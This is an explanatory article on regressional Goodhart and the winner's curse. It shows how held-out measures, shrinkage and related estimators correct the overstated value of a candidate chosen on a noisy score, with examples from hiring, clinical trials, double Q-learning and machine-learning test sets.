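# Held-out validation against regressional Goodhart: estimating the true value of a candidate chosen on a noisy measure

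## Why the top-scoring candidate falls short of its score

Regressional Goodhart is a statistical effect that arises when someone uses an imperfect measure to choose among many candidates, such as job applicants, drugs in early trials, contract bids or trained machine-learning models. A high score is partly merit and partly luck. Choosing the highest score selects for both, so the winner is usually worth less than its score. The usual way to estimate the winner's true value is held-out validation, which means scoring it again with a second measure that played no part in the choice.

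Suppose a firm has one post to fill and gives all 100 applicants the same written test. The firm cares about how well each applicant would do the job, which we call the applicant's true value, V. It cannot observe V before hiring, so it uses the test score as a proxy, or measure, U. The error, X, is U minus V, assuming that the score and job performance are on the same scale. An applicant who slept badly has a negative error, and one who happened to revise the right chapter has a positive one. Even if the errors average out to zero for anyone who might take the test, the firm should expect the top scorer to perform below her score.

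### Goodhart's law and its four types

The effect is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) starts from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Neither wording explains how the collapse happens. Scott Garrabrant proposed in an online post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the name covers at least four different mechanisms, and *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) worked them out further.

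In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy value also selects for the gap between the proxy and the goal. Height is correlated with basketball ability and directly helps, yet in Garrabrant's example the best player is only 6′3″, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy reaches values so extreme that its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8′11″, owed his height to a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball at all. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy and the goal are correlated but the proxy doesn't cause the goal, so raising the proxy leaves the goal unchanged. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents with their own goals learn which proxy the chooser uses and arrange to score well on it.

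The regressional and extremal types are easy to confuse because both concern the top of the scale. Garrabrant separates them with an example in which proxy and goal are correlated and normally distributed, even at the extremes. In that case, the extremal effect disappears and the regressional one remains. He considers the regressional type the mildest of the four but also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy is not exactly the goal.

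### From unbiased scores to a biased winner

The model behind regressional Goodhart is U = V + X, where U is the score, V is the true value, and X is an error that averages zero whatever the true value. Such scores are unbiased, meaning that if one applicant could take the test over and over, her average score would be her true value.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, use an example with two alternatives to show how selecting the higher score leads to overestimation. Suppose the two alternatives have the same true value, and each score is equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. There are four equally likely outcomes. In three of them at least one score is too high, so whoever picks the higher score overestimates by a point. In the fourth both are too low, and the chooser underestimates by a point. The average overestimate is therefore half a point,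 and it comes from the selection, since neither score is biased on its own.

The result does not depend on coin-flip errors. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a proof that takes two steps. Let T be the candidate with the top score and B the candidate that is in truth the best. Then

U(T) − V(T) ≥ U(T) − V(B) ≥ U(B) − V(B).

The left-hand inequality holds because B is worth at least as much as T, and the right-hand one because T scored at least as high as B. B was not chosen by its score, so its error, U(B) − V(B), averages zero. T's score minus its true value is never smaller than that error, so its average is at least zero. Leaving ties aside, the average is above zero if noise has any chance of putting a candidate other than B on top. The proof does not assume that the errors have a particular distribution or are independent across candidates.

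This expected excess is called the winner's curse. The term comes from bidding, where the firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid is likely the one that most underestimated its costs. Decision analysts call the same quantity the optimizer's curse, or the expected disappointment.

Errors affect who comes top only if they differ between candidates. If the test was too easy for everybody, all 100 scores are too high by the same amount and the ranking stays the same. If the errors of the two alternatives always have the same sign, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the chosen one's score is right on average. Positive correlation makes the curse smaller, and Smith and Winkler expected it to be common in practice because the estimates in one analysis often share an ingredient (their example is an estimate of how much oil a field holds). Negative correlation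 should make the curse larger.

### How large the shortfall is

For normal variables one can say exactly how much of a given score to believe. Let V and X be independent and normal, and set the average candidate at zero. Look for the number b that makes the remainder V − bU uncorrelated with U. Since X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is just var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(X). The remainder is then uncorrelated with U when var(V) − b(var(V) + var(X)) = 0, which fixes b. Now for variables that are jointly normal, to be uncorrelated is to be independent, so the remainder averages zero at every score. What is left is

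E[V | U] = U · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. It is one for a perfect measure, so the score needs no correction. If the measure is mostly noise, the fraction is near zero, and the best guess about any candidate, however high its score, is that it is about average. Multiplying each score by this fraction is a form of shrinkage, which analysts of online experiments routinely use.

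Suppose the true values of the 100 applicants and the errors of the test are both standard normal (mean zero, standard deviation one). We call the test's error X1 to distinguish it from the error of a second measure. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. The fraction in the formula is one half, so the top scorer's expected true value is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is luck. Her having the highest score requires no further correction, because once we know her own score, the other 99 scores carry no information about her true value.

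An applicant drawn at random would have an expected true value of zero, while the best of the hundred applicants would have an expected true value of about 2.51. The top scorer's expected true value is about seven-tenths of that. The typical top scorer is therefore worth less than her score and, separately, less than the typical best applicant. Only the second shortfall is meaningful when the proxy and the goal are in different units, as height and basketball ability are.

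The overstatement grows with the number of candidates and the amount of noise. The table is calculated from the formula, assuming the true values are standard normal.

| Candidates | Standard deviation of the error | Expected top score | Expected true value of the winner | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
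| 100 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.61 | 1.12 | 4.49 |

Testing more candidates produces a better winner, although its score is less trustworthy. More noise raises the top score but lowers the value the firm gets, so a very high top score may be a sign of a bad test. For example, the winner scores far higher when the error has a standard deviation of 2 than when it has one of 0.5, but it is worth half as much.

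Smith and Winkler's examples hold the true values fixed and let only the scores vary. When the alternatives have equal true values and independent normal errors, the expected disappointment is 0.56 standard deviations of the error with two alternatives, 0.85 with three, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (Muehlhauser, 2011) gives about 2 for thirty. The expected disappointment keeps growing as alternatives are added, but more slowly. Equal values are in a sense the worst case, as Smith and Winkler remark, because the winner's whole lead is then noise.

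When the alternatives really differ, the best one wins more often on merit and the expected disappointment shrinks. Smith and Winkler (2006) simulated a choice among three alternatives with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, but an error in the simulation made the disappointment too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), a *Correction* to the paper, raised it from 0.22 to 0.54 at a Δ of 1.0, which equals one standard deviation of the measurement error, and from 0.05 to 0.21 at a Δ of 2.0. A clear favourite therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At a Δ of 2.0, the chooser picks the truly best alternative 92% of the time and still overestimates the chosen alternative by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average.

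### When the error has heavy tails

In the normal model, harder selection always raises the chosen candidate's expected true value, by half a point for each extra point of score. The other half adds to the overstatement. This result depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly the chance of an extreme error falls off. For some tails, harder selection doesn't raise the expected true value.

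If the true value V and the error X are both standard normal, a candidate that scores 10 most likely got about 5 from each, because a single normal draw of 10 is far rarer than two draws of 5. If V is still normal but the error has a heavy tail, so that the chance of its exceeding x falls only as 1/x³, an error of 10 is rare but much more likely than a true value of 5. Nearly all candidates that score 10 or more then got there through one large error, which would have produced a high score almost regardless of their true value, so on average they are little better than other candidates. With these distributions, the expected true value of candidates that score above a high threshold t is roughly 3/t, which is about 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at a threshold of 100. With normal errors it would be above 5 and above 50.

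The general theorem gives conditions under which the expected true value of candidates scoring above t, E[V | U > t], returns to the plain average E[V] as t grows without limit. The true value V and the error X must be independent, and V must have a finite mean. The error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them accounts for nearly all of it. Power-law and log-normal errors are subexponential. The tail of V must also be thinner than the tail of X by more than a linear factor, meaning that t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p greater than 1. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential, as a normal error's does, and V has a finite mean and no upper bound, then E[V | U > t] rises without limit as t grows.

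El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out an intermediate case, in which the true value is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Selection helps at first and then reaches a plateau, where a higher threshold changes the scores of the selected candidates but not their expected true value. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when further selection is useless and a strong one when it is harmful, and they get the strong version from power-law errors with a thicker tail than the true value's. Harmful here means worse than milder selection. The expected true value rises, peaks at a moderate threshold, and then falls back towards the average. As long as error and true value are independent, selection can never do worse on average than picking at random. For any fixed error x, scoring above t means having a true value above t − x, and candidates above a cutoff on true value are on average no worse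 than candidates in general.

That lower bound is no longer guaranteed when the error and the true value are not independent. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) construct a case where large errors tend to occur with small true values, and the expected true value of the selected candidates falls to the lowest possible value.

The theorems do not establish how often real measures have errors of this kind, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on the question. If a score has a floor and a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions answered correctly, and the true value has the same bounds, the error cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense. The danger is greater for open-ended quantities such as earnings or viewing time.

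### Whether the regressional effect is Goodhart's law

There is a case for leaving the regressional type out of Goodhart's law. Setting aside men like Wadlow, seven-footers are still better basketball players on average than men of 6′3″, and a scout who knows only heights does best to take the tallest. Height was an imperfect guide before the scout used it, and it is no worse a guide at the top of the range than in the middle. So it has not ceased to be a good measure, and no regularity has collapsed. Likewise, in the normal model, each extra point of score raises the expected true value by half a point at every level. On this view the regressional type is little more than the truism that people cannot perfectly optimise something they measure imperfectly.

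The objection is historically correct, and Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed. They define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy under optimization. Whether the regressional type fits that definition depends on which relationship is meant.

The correlation between score and true value does collapse under strict selection. It is about 0.71 among all the firm's possible applicants and about 0.30 among those in the top 1% by score, and it goes to zero as the selection gets stricter. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this decline is extremely slow when the errors are normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the correlation goes to zero even when error and true value are correlated (short of perfectly), but that the true value keeps rising as long as it varies more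 than the error does. They call this combination benign Goodhart. A fair objection is that a correlation coefficient normally drops when one looks at a narrow range of scores, so the collapse is a result of narrowing the range.

When the firm reads the winner's score, it relies on scores being right on average. They are right on average across the 100 applicants, but the score of the one the firm hires is too high, by 1.77 in the example. The test still ranks applicants as well as it did before, but it stopped being a good measure of how good the winner is once the firm used it to choose. This is close to what Strathern's sentence claims, so the name "regressional Goodhart" is defensible, as long as it refers to the test's accuracy about the winner and not to its ability to rank applicants.

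### Choosing well and knowing what one has chosen

Choosing a candidate and estimating its true value are separate aims, and the regressional effect by itself harms only the estimate. In the normal model, the expected true value rises with the score, so the top scorer is still the best pick, and Garrabrant advises continuing to choose the option with the largest proxy value. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the same point about decision trees in *The optimizer's curse* (2026). He writes that the naive estimate is too optimistic because it is based on choices that look good, not that the decisions themselves are bad.

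The advice assumes that every candidate's score is equally noisy. Suppose one applicant scores 3 on a short test whose error has variance 3, and another scores 2 on a long test whose error has variance 1. True values have variance 1, as before. The formula gives an estimate of 0.75 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, so the firm should take the second, despite the lower score. The advice also assumes that errors are not heavy-tailed. When they are, the most extreme score may be a worse choice than a moderately high one.

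Even when the choice is right, a wrong estimate can do damage, because it usually feeds into a further decision. Suppose the firm already has someone in the post whose true value it knows to be 2.5. The top applicant's score of 3.55 looks like a clear improvement, but replacing the incumbent would on average lower the value the firm gets from the post by about 0.7. The errors also don't cancel out over many choices, because they are biased in the same direction. Gelman's decision tree has many branches, each with a choice between two options, and adding up the estimated payoffs of the better-looking options systematically overestimates the value of the whole tree.

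One remedy, which Smith and Winkler propose, is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, describe how accurate the scores are, and use Bayes' rule to calculate each candidate's expected true value given its score. The formula for the normal case is the simplest instance. If the distributions are right, the disappointment disappears on average. Ben-Haim objects that one must first obtain these distributions. A firm that has never tracked how its test scores relate to job performance does not know var(V) or var(X), so its correction will be only as good as its guesses.

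Garrabrant's other suggestion applies when people have a second proxy whose error is independent of the error in the first. They can choose with the first and use "the second proxy to get an accurate expectation of the true value". He adds that people do this when they set aside some of their training data for testing. The firm would give its chosen applicant a fresh test and use the new score as its estimate. It would not need to know either variance, but it would need some assurance that the luck that put her on top in the first test does not affect her score in the second.

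## When a second measure gives an unbiased estimate

In the running example, the top scorer out of 100 applicants scores 3.55 on average and has an average true value of 1.77, but the firm sees only the score. Suppose the firm gives her a second test, which played no part in the choice. Call the first measure U1 and the second U2, with errors X1 and X2, so that U1 = V + X1 and U2 = V + X2 for every candidate. Let T be the chosen candidate.

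The second score is an unbiased estimate of T's true value if two conditions hold. The choice must depend only on the first measure, and the second measure's error must average zero whatever the true values and the first errors happen to be. In symbols, suppose E[X2(i) | V, X1] = 0 for every candidate i, where V and X1 stand for the whole lists of true values and first errors. Then

E[U2(T)] = E[V(T)].

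To prove this, fix the true values and first errors of all 100 applicants. Together they determine every first score, and so they determine who wins. Say it is applicant 37. Her second score differs from her true value by X2(37), which by assumption averages zero in this situation. The same goes for every other situation and whoever wins in it, so the overall average is zero too. Write 1{T = i} for a quantity that is one when the firm chooses candidate i and zero otherwise. Then, summing over candidates,

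E[U2(T) − V(T)] = Σ E[1{T = i} · E[X2(i) | V, X1]] = 0.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post on Smith and Winkler's article, proves the result in much the same way, by considering each possible winner. The argument fails for the first score because applicant 37 wins mostly when her first error, X1(37), is high, so that error does not average zero in the cases where she wins.

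If X2 is standard normal and independent of everything else, the top scorer's second score averages 1.77, which matches her average true value. The proof does not need normal errors, and it requires no assumptions about the first measure. The first test may be biased or badly skewed, and the firm may choose the third-highest scorer instead. The first errors may even have such heavy tails that the top scorer is little better than average. The firm will find this out from her second score, which will still be right on average.

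### What the two conditions rule out

The condition on the choice applies to every decision that affects who is chosen, not just the final pick. Suppose a manager sees the second marks while deciding whom to shortlist, how to weight the questions on the first test, or when to stop recruiting. The errors in those marks then influence who ends up on top, and the second score is no longer held out.

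It isn't enough for the second test's error to average zero across all applicants. Suppose the test is too easy for weak applicants and too hard for strong ones, so that its error is X2 = −0.3V. This error averages zero over the applicants and is unrelated to the first error. But the chosen applicant is usually a good one, and good applicants score below their true value on this test. Her second score averages 1.24, while her true value averages 1.77.

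The second score can be biased even when the two errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the first error is equally likely to be −1, 0 or +1. The second error is +1 whenever the first is −1 or +1, and −2 whenever the first is 0. Both errors average zero, and their correlation is zero. If 100 equally good applicants take both tests, the winner on the first almost certainly has a first error of +1, so her second score is also one point too high. Correlation measures only the linear relationship between the errors, while selection favors high first errors, where the second error can still have a nonzero average. If the errors are jointly normal, zero correlation implies independence, so this problem can't arise.

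People usually try to meet the condition by collecting fresh data. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether the smallest improvement that matters to patients depends on how ill the patients were at the start. If they sort patients by the same starting score they use to calculate the improvement, the error in that score affects both steps and can produce a dependence that isn't there. *Assessing baseline dependency of anchor-based minimal important change (MIC)* recommends sorting on a separate starting measurement. Repeating the same questionnaire might be ideal but is often not feasible. A different questionnaire also protects against the false finding, but if it correlates only weakly with the original, it may separate mild cases from severe ones too poorly to detect a real dependence.

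### When the two measures share error

Suppose both tests are multiple choice, and some applicants are good at multiple choice without being good at the job. The errors in their two scores will then be correlated, so part of the first score's overstatement will reappear in the second.

For normal errors that are independent of the true values, one can say how much. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, and let σ1 and σ2 be their standard deviations. Look for the number c that makes the remainder X2 − cX1 uncorrelated with X1. The covariance of the two errors is ρσ1σ2 and the variance of X1 is σ1², so c = ρσ1σ2/σ1² = ρσ2/σ1. Since the errors are jointly normal, the remainder is independent of X1 and averages zero for the chosen candidate. What is left is

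E[X2(T)] = ρ · (σ2/σ1) · E[X1(T)].

The share of the overstatement that remains is therefore the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. With two equally noisy tests and a correlation of 0.5, half of the original 1.77 remains, so the chosen applicant's second score averages about 2.66, which is 0.89 too high.

Making the second test more precise usually doesn't reduce the bias, even though σ2 appears in the formula. If each error is a shared part S plus a part of its own, the covariance of the errors is var(S), and the surviving share of the overstatement is var(S)/var(X1), which doesn't depend on the second test's own noise. If the firm makes the second test ten times as long, σ2 falls, but the correlation between the errors rises and the two changes cancel. The firm gets a more precise estimate, but half of the overstatement remains as long as the questions are still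 multiple choice.

The firm also cannot find the shared error by comparing scores. Consider another firm whose applicants have true values with variance 1.5 instead of 1, and whose two tests have independent errors with variance 0.5. Its top scorer also averages 3.55 on the first test and 2.66 on the second. The two firms' pairs of scores have exactly the same joint distribution, so a firm could not tell which case it is in from the scores alone, however many it had. But 2.66 is the top scorer's average true value only in the second firm, and is 0.89 too high in the first. To distinguish the two cases, a firm needs other information, such as how the tests were built or how earlier recruits turned out.

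A constant bias in the second measure shifts the estimate by the same amount. If the second test is half a point too easy for everyone, the winner's second score averages 2.27. The same bias in the first test would do no harm, because it wouldn't change the ranking. If the firm wants to compare the winner with the person already in the post, it can remove the bias by giving both of them the second test and subtracting one score from the other.

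### What "unbiased" does not promise

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one case. If the second error is standard normal, the second score misses the true value by more than a point about a third of the time. The firm can reduce this noise by testing the chosen applicant several more times and averaging the scores, if the tests' errors are independent. This may be cheap because the firm has only one person to retest.

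The guarantee also applies to the average over all the occasions when someone makes a choice and takes a second measurement, not to a subset selected by the second score. Say the firm replaces its incumbent, whose true value is 2.5, whenever the top applicant's second score is above 2.5. In the roughly 28% of cases where this happens, the second score averages about 3.3 but the applicant's true value averages about 2.3, so the firm loses on average by the exchange. The winner's curse now applies to the second measure too, because it has become part of the choice. A journal that prints only successful replications creates the same bias for its readers, even if every replication was sound.

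Whether an estimate is biased depends on which data are used to decide if the result counts. In a two-stage clinical trial, researchers test several treatments in the first stage and take the best one on to new patients in the second. They may stop after the first stage if even the best treatment looks unlikely to work. *Conditionally unbiased estimation in phase II/III clinical trials with early stopping* covers the case where results count only if the trial continues. An estimate from the second-stage data alone is still unbiased, because the decision to continue used only first-stage data. But a standard estimator that combines both stages is unbiased only if trials always continue, and becomes biased when some of them stop.

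If the firm also selects on the second measure, the winner's second score is biased upward, just as the first was. Suppose ten finalists have the same true value and the firm picks the one with the highest second score. That score overstates the winner's true value by about 1.54 standard deviations of the second measure's error on average, which is Smith and Winkler's figure for ten equal alternatives. To get an unbiased estimate for the person it picks, the firm needs a third measure that it used in neither round.

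### The price of holding data back

A measure that the firm reserves for the estimate can't help with the choice. If all 100 applicants take both tests and the firm chooses on the average of the two scores, the error of that average has a variance of one half. By the formula for the normal case, the fraction of the score expected to be true value rises from a half to two-thirds, and the winner's expected true value rises from 1.77 to 2.05. But her expected average score is 3.07, about one point too high, and the firm has no unused measure to correct it.

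The comparison slightly understates the case for holding back, because choosing on both tests takes 200 sittings, while testing everyone once and retesting only the winner takes 101. Holding back has a greater disadvantage when the data already exist for every candidate, as when an analyst must split a single dataset. Suppose the two tests are halves of one long test that all the applicants have taken, and the firm can use any share of the questions to choose and the rest to estimate. The table is calculated from the normal model, and the typical error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error.

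| Share of questions used to choose | Expected true value of the winner | Typical error of the held-out estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 1.77 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 90% | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| 100% | 2.05 | no estimate |

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes this as a choice between worse decisions and worse, but still unbiased, estimates. The best split depends on what the firm will do with the estimate. If it will hire the winner regardless of the estimate, it should use nearly all the questions to choose. If it must decide whether she is better than the incumbent, an estimate that is typically off by more than two points won't help much.

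### Using the first score as well

Even after the firm has the second score, the biased first score carries information about the chosen applicant, and an estimate that ignores it is noisier than it needs to be. In the running example, where the firm chooses on the first test alone, the possible estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate of the winner's true value | Formula | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
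| First score as it stands | U1 | 1.93 |
| Second score alone | U2 | 1.00 |
| First score after shrinkage | U1/2 | 0.71 |
| Bayesian combination of both scores | (U1 + U2)/3 | 0.58 |

The combination is simple because the firm has three equally reliable guesses about the applicant's true value: the average applicant's value of zero, the first score and the second score. Each guess has an error variance of one, and their plain average, (0 + U1 + U2)/3, has an error variance of one third. The combination also gives the firm a sound rule for replacing the incumbent. An applicant with a first score of 3.55 needs a second score of at least 3.95 to bring the estimate up to 2.5.

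Shrinkage alone gives a better estimate than the second score, so a firm that knew its variances could skip the second test. But shrinkage and the combination both depend on a correct prior distribution for the true values. If the firm believes that the variance of true values is 4 when it is 1, it will multiply the first score by 4/5 instead of 1/2 and estimate the winner's value at 2.84 on average, more than a point too high. The combination is less biased, averaging 2.36. The second score uses no prior, so it still averages 1.77, the winner's average true value.

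*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains why mistakes in this direction are likely. People who know little about the candidates tend to adopt a wide, flat prior, and with a flat enough prior the Bayesian estimate is practically the raw score. If the true values come from a narrower distribution, some of the winner's curse remains. For this case, Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, in which the average candidate's value is estimated partly from the scores.

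Statisticians who work on clinical trials have found a way to use both scores without a prior. Patients are expensive, so it is hard to justify ignoring the first stage of a trial. *The benefits of covariate adjustment for adaptive multi-arm designs* calls the estimate from second-stage data alone "unbiased but inefficient". But pooling the winner's data from both stages gives an estimate that is biased upwards, "potentially seriously so" according to *Empirical Bayes estimation of the selected treatment mean for two-stage drop-the-loser trials*.

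The solution, which goes back to Cohen and Sackrowitz in 1989, starts from the unbiased second score. It replaces that score with its expected value given the pooled score, the other candidates' first scores and the fact that this candidate won. By a general result, the Rao–Blackwell theorem, such a replacement keeps the estimate unbiased and can only reduce its variance. For two tests whose errors are independent and standard normal, the estimate works out as

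A − (1/√2) · φ(w)/Φ(w), with w = √2 · (A − R).

A is the average of the winner's two scores, R is the runner-up's first score, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution functions. The estimate is A minus a correction that depends on how close the runner-up came. Suppose the winner scores 3.5 on the first test and 1.7 on the second, so A is 2.6. If the runner-up scored 3.0, luck may well have decided which came first, and the correction is 0.84, for an estimate of 1.76. If the runner-up scored only 1.0, the winner would almost surely have come first anyway, so the correction is 0.02 and the estimate is 2.58.

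The method needs no assumption about how true values are distributed, but it does assume normal errors. The formula above also assumes known variances, which is common in this literature but unlikely to hold in practice. Cohen and Sackrowitz had an estimator for the single best candidate when the common variance is unknown, and *Conditionally unbiased estimation in the normal setting with unknown variances* (Robertson and Glimm, 2018) extends it to several selected candidates and to stages of unequal size. Conditioning on the selection is harder when a trial drops treatments over more than two stages. *Conditionally unbiased and near unbiased estimation of the selected treatment mean* (Bowden and Glimm, 2013) offers estimates for that case, though some are only nearly unbiased. The second score alone is easy to calculate, and it is easy to see why it works.

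### The value of the chosen candidate and the value of the best

The second score estimates the true value of the applicant the firm chose, which may be lower than that of the best applicant available. In the example, the chosen applicant is worth 1.77 on average and the best of the 100 is worth 2.51. The same distinction applies in genetics, where researchers scan the genome for variants associated with a disease and then measure the leading ones again in a replication study. *Unbiased estimation of odds ratios* defines its target as the true effect of the variant that ranked first in the scan, which may not be the variant with the largest true effect.

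The second score underestimates the best candidate's value on average, by 0.74 in the example, where the first score overestimates it by 1.04. The second score is too low because the chosen candidate is sometimes worth less than the best one and never worth more. This bias disappears only if the chooser is certain to pick a best candidate, for instance when all candidates have the same true value. The top first score's overestimate is largest in that case.

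No estimator of the largest true value is unbiased in general. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) reviews the proofs, the first of which dealt with two normal distributions. The reason is that the larger of two true values has a kink where they are equal, while an estimate's average over normal noise changes smoothly as the true values change, so the average can't match the larger value everywhere.

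The undershoot can even be larger than the overshoot it replaces. Van Hasselt simulated choosing an internet advertisement by its click rate, and compared the highest observed rate with estimates from cross-validation, a form of sample splitting that uses each part of the data in turn to choose and to estimate. With 1,000 advertisements that all had a true click rate of 50% and 100 visitors each, the highest observed rate was on average more than 15 percentage points too high, while cross-validation was unbiased. He then spread the true rates of 30 advertisements evenly between 2% and 5% and gave each 10,000 visitors. Here the highest observed rate was the most accurate estimate, and every form of cross-validation he tested had a larger bias. When he divided the same total of 300,000 visitors among 3,000 advertisements, the highest observed rate was again the least accurate estimate.

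A Bayesian estimate of the best value can also be biased. Van Hasselt's example has two fair coins, each tossed twice, and an analyst who considers every probability of heads equally likely. On average, the analyst's estimate for the better coin is 0.658, which is 0.158 too high. The prior implies that the better of two coins has an expected probability of heads of two-thirds, even though it looks neutral about each coin. Van Hasselt presents this bias as larger than that of taking the higher observed frequency, which he puts at 0.156. Counting the possible outcomes gives 0.188 instead, so the Bayesian estimate is slightly less biased.

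This matters to someone who wants to know how good the best available option is, but not to a firm that wants to know what its new employee is worth. A well-known example is a learning algorithm that must estimate the value of a situation, assuming the algorithm acts as well as possible from then on.

### Double Q-learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each action it moves the estimate towards

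r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, γ is the discount on later rewards, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The maximum uses one set of noisy estimates both to pick the next action and to value it. It is therefore too high on average, and since each estimate feeds into the estimates for earlier situations, the excess spreads.

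Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) used a simulation of roulette to show how large the overestimate can get. The program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away, which was worth $0. Almost every bet lost 5.3 cents on average, so the right decision was to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of learning about every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. When the weight given to new experience declined more slowly, the estimates fell to about $9.60. The ranking of the bets hardly mattered, since nearly all were equally bad. The harm came from comparing an inflated estimate with the true value of walking away, much as a firm might compare a candidate's inflated score with its incumbent's.

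Double Q-learning keeps two tables of estimates, QA and QB, and updates one of them at random after each action. When it updates QA, it finds the action a* that looks best according to QA, but takes that action's value from QB:

r + γ · QB(s′, a*).

When the program updates QB, the tables swap roles. It updates each table from a separate share of its experience, so the luck that made a* look good in QA should not affect its value in QB. The separation isn't perfect, because each table's updates also use the other's values. The program can still use both tables to choose its next action. In the roulette game, the new method came close to the true values much faster and showed no significant underestimation. This fits the theory, because when nearly all the options are equally good, a wrong choice is usually only slightly worse than the best one.

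Van Hasselt notes that the method is "not a full solution" to finding the value of the best action, because a* may not be the best action, in which case the estimate is too low. In a second experiment, a small maze with very noisy rewards, double Q-learning earned much more than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was not much closer to the truth. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which underestimation slowed learning and hurt performance more than overestimation did.

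Later versions of the method show what happens when the two estimates share error. Modern programs replace the table with a neural network, and a popular version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second estimator, so the two share most of their errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, tested Double DQN on 57 Atari video games and found that it overestimated in all but one. They then trained two estimators that shared most of one network but learned from different batches of experience, which reduced the overestimation in 42 of the games. When they gave the estimators entirely separate networks, the overestimation fell much further and often turned into underestimation, as expected from the theory when errors are closer to independent. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*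 (2026) applies the same principle to a larger group of networks, initialized independently to keep their errors only weakly correlated.

Making the estimators more independent did not always improve play. By a standard summary of scores across the 57 games, the estimators with a shared network did 31% better than Double DQN, while those with separate networks did only 23% better. On a subset of 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues also split the stored experience in two, so that no experience trained both estimators. Overestimation fell again, but the separate networks played substantially worse, with only half the experience each to learn from.

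## Test sets in machine learning, and what happens when they are reused

The most familiar second measure is a machine-learning test set, a set of labelled examples that a researcher sets aside before training and uses only to estimate how good the chosen model is. But researchers usually reuse test sets. Thousands of people may work with a popular one over a decade, and many of them look at earlier scores before deciding what to try next. The test set then influences which model they choose, so its scores may become too high. In theory the excess can be very large, but it was small in most of the cases researchers have checked.

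### Training, validation and test data

Suppose a researcher has 12,000 labelled photographs and wants a program that recognises cats. She splits the photographs at random into 10,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. She trains 50 versions with different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training starts, such as the size of each adjustment. She picks the version with the highest accuracy on the validation set, then measures its accuracy on the test set.

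The 50 trained versions are the candidates. The true value V of each is its accuracy on all the photographs that could have come from the same source.

| Data | Use | Place in the two-measure model | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | Fits each version | Produces the candidates | The version has adapted to these very photographs |
| Validation set | Chooses among versions | First measure, U1 | Which photographs happen to be in the set |
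| Test set | Estimates the winner's accuracy | Second measure, U2 | Which photographs happen to be in the set |

No version trained on the validation photographs, so each version's validation score is unbiased, but picking the highest score introduces an upward bias called the winner's curse. If all 50 versions had a true accuracy of 80%, each score on 1,000 photographs would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points, and the highest of 50 independent scores would be on average 2.2 standard deviations too high. The winner's validation accuracy would then average 82.8%, while its test accuracy would average 80%. The real excess is usually smaller, because all the versions are scored on the same photographs and tend to get the same ones wrong.

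The training score is a much worse guide, because training itself selects a model from an enormous number of possible ones by their scores on the training photographs.

### Cross-validation and nested cross-validation

When data are scarce, a researcher may not want to set aside 1,000 photographs for each purpose. She can instead use five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five equal parts. For each hyperparameter setting, she trains five models, each on a different four of the parts, and scores each model on the remaining part. The average of the five scores is the setting's cross-validation score. It uses every example, so it is less noisy than a score from one small validation set.

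Cross-validation tests a model on examples that weren't used to train it. But if a researcher uses cross-validation scores to pick the best of 50 settings, the winner's score tends to be too high as an estimate of its true performance, because picking the highest score favors settings that scored well partly by chance.

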